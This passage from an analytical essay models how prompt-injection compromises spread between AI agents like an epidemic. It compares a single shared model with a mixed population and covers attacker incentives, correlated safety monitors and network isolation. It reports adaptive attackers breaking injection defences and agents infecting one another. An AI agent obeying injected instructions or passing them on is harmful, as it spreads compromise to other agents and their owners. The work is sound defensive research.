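| The robust model | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| The weak model | 0.05 | 2.1 |

The formula for two models gives

R0 = ½ [2.225 + √(1.975² + 4 × 1.5 × 0.05)],

which is about 2.1, more than eight times the original value. Nearly all of it comes from weak agents infecting one another. If cleaned agents can be reinfected, the strain settles at about 54% of the weak agents and 3% of the robust ones. Before the change, no lasting infection was possible, so the owners of the robust agents are worse off although they changed nothing themselves.

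With these probabilities, R0 stays below 1 as long as weak agents make up less than about 22% of the population. The result also depends on the starting point. If every agent had originally run the weak model, R0 would have been 4.2, and moving half of them to the robust model would have halved it. If the added model had been as robust as the first, with an infection probability of 0.05 within each model and 0.02 between them, R0 would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.175. In all three cases, the effective number of models based on usage shares rises from one to two, so an operator cannot use it to tell whether the change helped.

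Software engineers face a similar risk when they diversify programs. *PatchyBFT* (2026) uses language models to produce varied versions of a program that runs as several replicas and tolerates a limited number of failures. Rewriting the program may introduce new faults, including some that several versions share. The paper argues that this need not expose the whole system, because attackers exploit only a few bugs (it cites estimates of 1.3% and 3.7%). The system also has a further protection, since one compromised replica cannot take it over while enough of the others work correctly. A population of agents lacks this protection, so one compromised agent can infect the next.

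### The case for a single model

An operator might conclude that every agent should run the most robust model available. In the example, a population running only the robust model stays below the threshold as long as each infected agent reaches fewer than 20 others. One developer can also put all its effort into a single defence, whereas a mixed population's resistance to attack may depend on its weakest widely used model.

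Incentives may also favor a single provider. Nagaraj and Lee show that separate firms invest too little in preventing infections because each ignores the harm it passes to others. In their illustration with 200 connected firms, requiring each firm to meet the level of prevention that is best for the whole group lowers expected harm by 39%. By the same reasoning, one provider serving all the agents would have more reason to prevent spread between its customers, if it had to bear their losses.

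A single provider can also fix every agent at once by updating its hosted model, while a mixed population has to wait for several developers. Guan and colleagues note that conventional worms use a limited set of flaws, and that patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt their spread. But the provider has to act quickly, because infections multiply in each generation. A strain with an R0 of 4.2 causes about 1,300 infections in its fifth generation, whereas a strain with an R0 of 2.1 takes nearly ten generations to reach that number. If running one model instead of two doubles R0 in this way, the single developer has about half as long to stop the outbreak at the same size. The advantage of a single update largely disappears for open-weight models, because each company that runs its own copy has to install the update itself.

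Recent tests cast doubt on how much one defence or one update can achieve against an adaptive attacker. *Climbing the Hill* reports that a trained attacker broke a model using SecOPD, a training method designed to resist adaptive prompt injections, in 49% of single attempts. It does not report results for the same model without SecOPD, so the defence may still have helped. Meta reported that Muse-Spark-1.3 resists prompt injection better than version 1.2. An attacker trained on version 1.2 succeeded in 62% of attempts against that version and 45% against version 1.3. If every agent that adopted an attack had five contacts and passed on an equally effective attack, R0 would fall from 3.1 to 2.3.

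Training a defence against an automated attacker has a related weakness. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained together, and the attacker gradually settled on a narrow set of approaches. The defender then struggled with unfamiliar jailbreaks, possibly because it had seen too few kinds of attack. A developer could measure excellent robustness against such an attacker while the model remained vulnerable to a different style of attack.

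The choice therefore depends on how often attackers break each model as well as on how far an outbreak goes. Let b be the chance that somebody finds a strain in a given year that infects agents running the single model with probability 0.84. With five contacts and reinfection, the outbreak settles at 76% of all agents. If half of the agents run a second model and no strain crosses between the two, a strain on either model settles at 52% of its half, or 26% of the population. If b₂ is the chance for the second model, the average infected share over many years is

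0.76b with one model, and 0.26(b + b₂) with two.

Using two models gives a lower average infected share than using one if b₂, the second model's chance of being broken, is less than about 1.9 times b, the first model's chance. If both chances are 10%, using two models raises the chance of at least one outbreak from 10% to 19% but lowers the average infected share from 7.6% to 5.2%. If the second model's chance is 40% instead, the average rises to 13%. Nobody has measured b for any real model, and any attack transfer between the two models would make the mixture less attractive.

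### A shared model as a target

The comparison so far holds b constant regardless of how many agents run the model. Critics of concentration object that a popular model attracts more attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a monoculture increases the attacker's reward because an attack that works on one copy works on the others. It also argues that a monoculture leaves no different system to give a second opinion.

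Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a calculation. An attacker chooses between a system that K agents share and a single separate target. Attacking the shared system does harm M to every agent that depends on it, while the separate target yields harm v, however many agents there are. The attacker values each unit of harm at λ. Attacking the shared system costs an extra amount D, which includes both its stronger defences and the greater risk of punishment. The attacker prefers the shared system once K exceeds

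K* = (D + λv)/(λM).

If M and v are both 1 and D is 30, an attacker with λ = 1 chooses the shared system once more than 31 agents depend on it. An attacker who cares ten times as much about causing harm chooses it once more than 4 agents do. If the provider improves its defences until D is 60, the thresholds rise to 61 and 7, so stronger defences deter the first attacker much more than the second. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, the threshold is 35.8 agents for an attacker seeking profit and 4.7 for one seeking disruption. None of these numbers comes from data on real attacks.

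In a second version, the attacker also decides how much effort to spend, so the chance of a successful attack grows with the number of agents. In the published example, this chance is 0.05% with one agent and 5% with a hundred. The average harm per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes rises from 0.16 to its maximum of 1.15. If the chance of a successful attack were fixed, adding agents would not change this average.

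The conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a strike on the shared system succeeds and harms every agent that depends on it. A partly effective attack would bring a smaller reward. The second is that the attacker's cost does not depend on the number of agents. The case for concentration requires this second assumption to be false, because a provider with more customers can spend more on defence. If D grows by d for each additional agent, the attacker's net gain changes by λM − d per agent, so growth never makes the shared system worth attacking if d is at least λM. The dispute therefore depends on whether extra spending on defence raises the attacker's costs as fast as popularity raises the reward. For an attacker with a large λ, who mainly wants to cause damage, those costs would have to rise much faster.

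A long record of minor attacks does not show that a widely shared model is safe. Nagaraj and Lee point out that attackers seeking profit tend to choose small, poorly defended targets and probably account for most recorded incidents. Attackers seeking disruption may be rare but could cause most of the worst losses.

Concentration also makes accidents common to everyone. The same channel that delivers a patch to all agents can deliver a faulty update to all of them. Extra layers of protection may fail together as well if the provider builds them on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee consider N monitors whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of r. The error of their average has a variance equal to a single monitor's multiplied by

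r + (1 − r)/N.

If r is 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 37% of its original value, and adding more cannot reduce it below 30%. Building the monitors on different models could lower r, even if all the agents they watch run the same model.

An operator can also limit an outbreak by restricting contact between agents instead of changing models. In Nagaraj and Lee's network, a compromise with an R0 of 2 that takes hold reaches about 80% of agents. If the operator divides the agents into four isolated groups, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches at most 20% of all agents. An attacker who can start infections in all four groups reaches 80% again. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend giving the groups separate credentials and supply chains, but groups that run the same model still depend on one supplier for that model and its updates.
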